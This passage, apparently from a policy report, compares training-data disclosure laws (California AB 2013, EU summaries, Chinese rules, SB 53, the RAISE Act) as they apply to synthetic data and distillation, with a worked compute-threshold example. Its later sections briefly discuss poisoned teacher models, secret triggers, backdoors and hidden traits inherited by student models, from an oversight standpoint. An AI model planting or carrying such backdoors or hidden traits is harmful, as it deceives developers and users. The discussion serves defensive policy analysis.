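California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, lists 12 topics for this summary. On synthetic data, a developer need only state whether it used "synthetic data generation", and may choose to explain why. The statute defines this as using seed data to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics, which fits rewording a web page better than asking a model to invent a conversation from scratch.

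| What an overseer would want to know | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model | Name, if on the market; general information about others | Not expressly required |
| Prompts | Not required | Not expressly required |
| Filters | Only measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why |
| Share of synthetic data | Not required | Not expressly required |
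| Earlier teachers | Link to the generating model's summary, where available | Not expressly required |

Companies have published little under the law. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is one short document covering all of the company's systems. It names no specific datasets and states only that OpenAI uses synthetic data, without further detail on the subject. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes some of the company's own datasets as "generated using synthetic distilled data".

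The law contains no penalties of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, criticising xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law still applies. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI could undermine other AI disclosure laws.

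### China, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. During an inspection, providers must explain the sources, size and types of their training data and their rules for labelling it. In principle, this lets the authorities ask about synthetic data, but the public doesn't get this information. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. That check depends on what is visible in the text, so it would miss hidden traits.

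Since September 2025, Chinese providers have also had to put a label identifying the service in the metadata of generated files. The label disappears when someone copies the text into another document.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, concern severe risks from the most powerful models. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to describe their training data, though a developer might mention synthetic data when explaining how it manages a risk.

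### Counting the computing power behind synthetic data

Several laws use computing power to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Thakur and Hausenloy object that such thresholds don't account for what a student model inherits from its teacher. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) partly address this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, even if the developer later discarded it, but they don't count the computation used to train the teacher.

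An invented example shows the effect. The Commission estimates the computation for training a typical language model as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Generating text takes about a third as much per token, or 2*P*. Suppose a student with 70 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A teacher with 400 billion parameters wrote 8 trillion tokens for it, and the developer kept half. Generating all 8 trillion took another 6.4 × 10²⁴, so the total is about 1.27 × 10²⁵ and the student exceeds the threshold. If only the kept text counted, the total would be 9.5 × 10²⁴, just below it.

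If the same synthetic data were public, only the first figure would count and the student would fall well below the threshold. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. But this means the developers of two identical student models can have different legal duties, depending on whether anyone published the data.

A developer that buys answers from a closed model can't calculate the teacher's share of the computation without knowing the teacher's size, which companies often keep secret. The Commission accepts a provider's best estimate within a margin of 30%, but an outsider's guess about a secret model could easily be further off.

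Fine-tuning can fall almost entirely outside these rules. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 151 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. The fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. This company would probably not have to publish a summary naming the stronger model, even if most of the new ability came from that model.

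The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, so it could use this power to deal with unusually capable student models. It would first have to identify them, probably through tests.

SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which includes later fine-tuning of the same model but not the training of a separate teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, so it would miss cheaper ones. Lawmakers later agreed to amend the act, so this clause shows how a rule could handle distillation but may not match what developers must do in January.

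### The case against new disclosure duties

Developers mainly object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In its lawsuit, xAI argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is a weak reason to withhold a single sentence about synthetic data, but a stronger reason to withhold prompts and filters, which could be very useful to a competitor.

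Supporters of AB 2013 reply that the law demands much less than that. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label, since developers don't have to release datasets or source code. AI researchers argued in another brief that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data (summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026).

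NVIDIA's documentation shows that a large company can publish much more and stay in business. But NVIDIA mainly sells chips and benefits when other companies train models, so it has less to lose by publishing than a company that makes its money selling access to its model.

Confidential filing would meet much of this objection. A regulator could receive the prompts, filters and shares, while the public saw only the names of the generating models. This would also avoid revealing to attackers which teacher models and prompt collections are worth poisoning. But independent researchers, who discovered most of the problems with synthetic data, would be unable to use the records.

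Small developers have a separate complaint, because the work of compiling records doesn't shrink in proportion to revenue. California's AB 2013 has no minimum company size, and it covers people who fine-tune an existing model enough to materially change how it works. The Commission does ask small companies for a shorter list of scraped domains. So far, complying with AB 2013 seems to take little work, since OpenAI did it in fewer than 400 words. That is partly because the disclosure contains so little, and a version that helped auditors would take more work. A regulator could require detailed records only for the largest developers and for widely used teacher models, which affect many other models.

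The last objection is that records cannot reveal hidden traits. Even a complete and honest record of the owl experiment would list only harmless numbers as training data. But it would also show that the teacher and student had the same base model, and it might include the teacher's instruction to love owls. An auditor could use this information to test the student for the teacher's traits.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) supports a more cautious view of disclosure. It compares the new laws to nutrition labels on food, which have also had policy problems. Few chatbot users could judge the risk from a list of the models that generated the training data, so the information is mainly useful to specialists.

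### Which controls address which harms

The table compares four controls. Data inspection here means reading or filtering the training data.

| Harm | Access limits | Data inspection | Provenance records | Tests of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied ability | Slow copying of closed models; no help once weights are public | Weak, because harmless examples can pass on ability | Identify the teacher if the developer is honest | Strong, if testers also try retraining the model for harm |
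| Planted material | Little help | Catches crude poison, misses plausible text | Useful for tracing affected students | Good for biases on known topics, poor for secret triggers |
| Hidden traits | Little help | Unreliable | Show when teacher and student share a base model | Good only if testers know what to look for |
| Unintended bias | No help | Finds visible imbalances | Reveal filters and judges that could cause it | Strong, given enough real examples of each group |
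| Value drift | No help | Finds slanted opinions, misses the effects of training loops | Reveal repeated self-training | Strong, if repeated after each stage of training |

Access limits do little except slow the copying of closed models, so they can't replace the other controls. Data inspection is less effective than it sounds, but it has one advantage for open-weight models, because Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. This applies to dangerous knowledge that the developer kept out of the model, although OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that removing some of the material may not be enough.

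Tests are the best single control for most of these harms, and a regulator with limited resources could reasonably start with them. Provenance records are most useful after someone finds a fault. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular open-weight teacher model, regulators and customers would need to know quickly which other models had trained on its outputs. Testing every model for the backdoor's trigger would find some of them, but developers' records could also identify those that passed the test.
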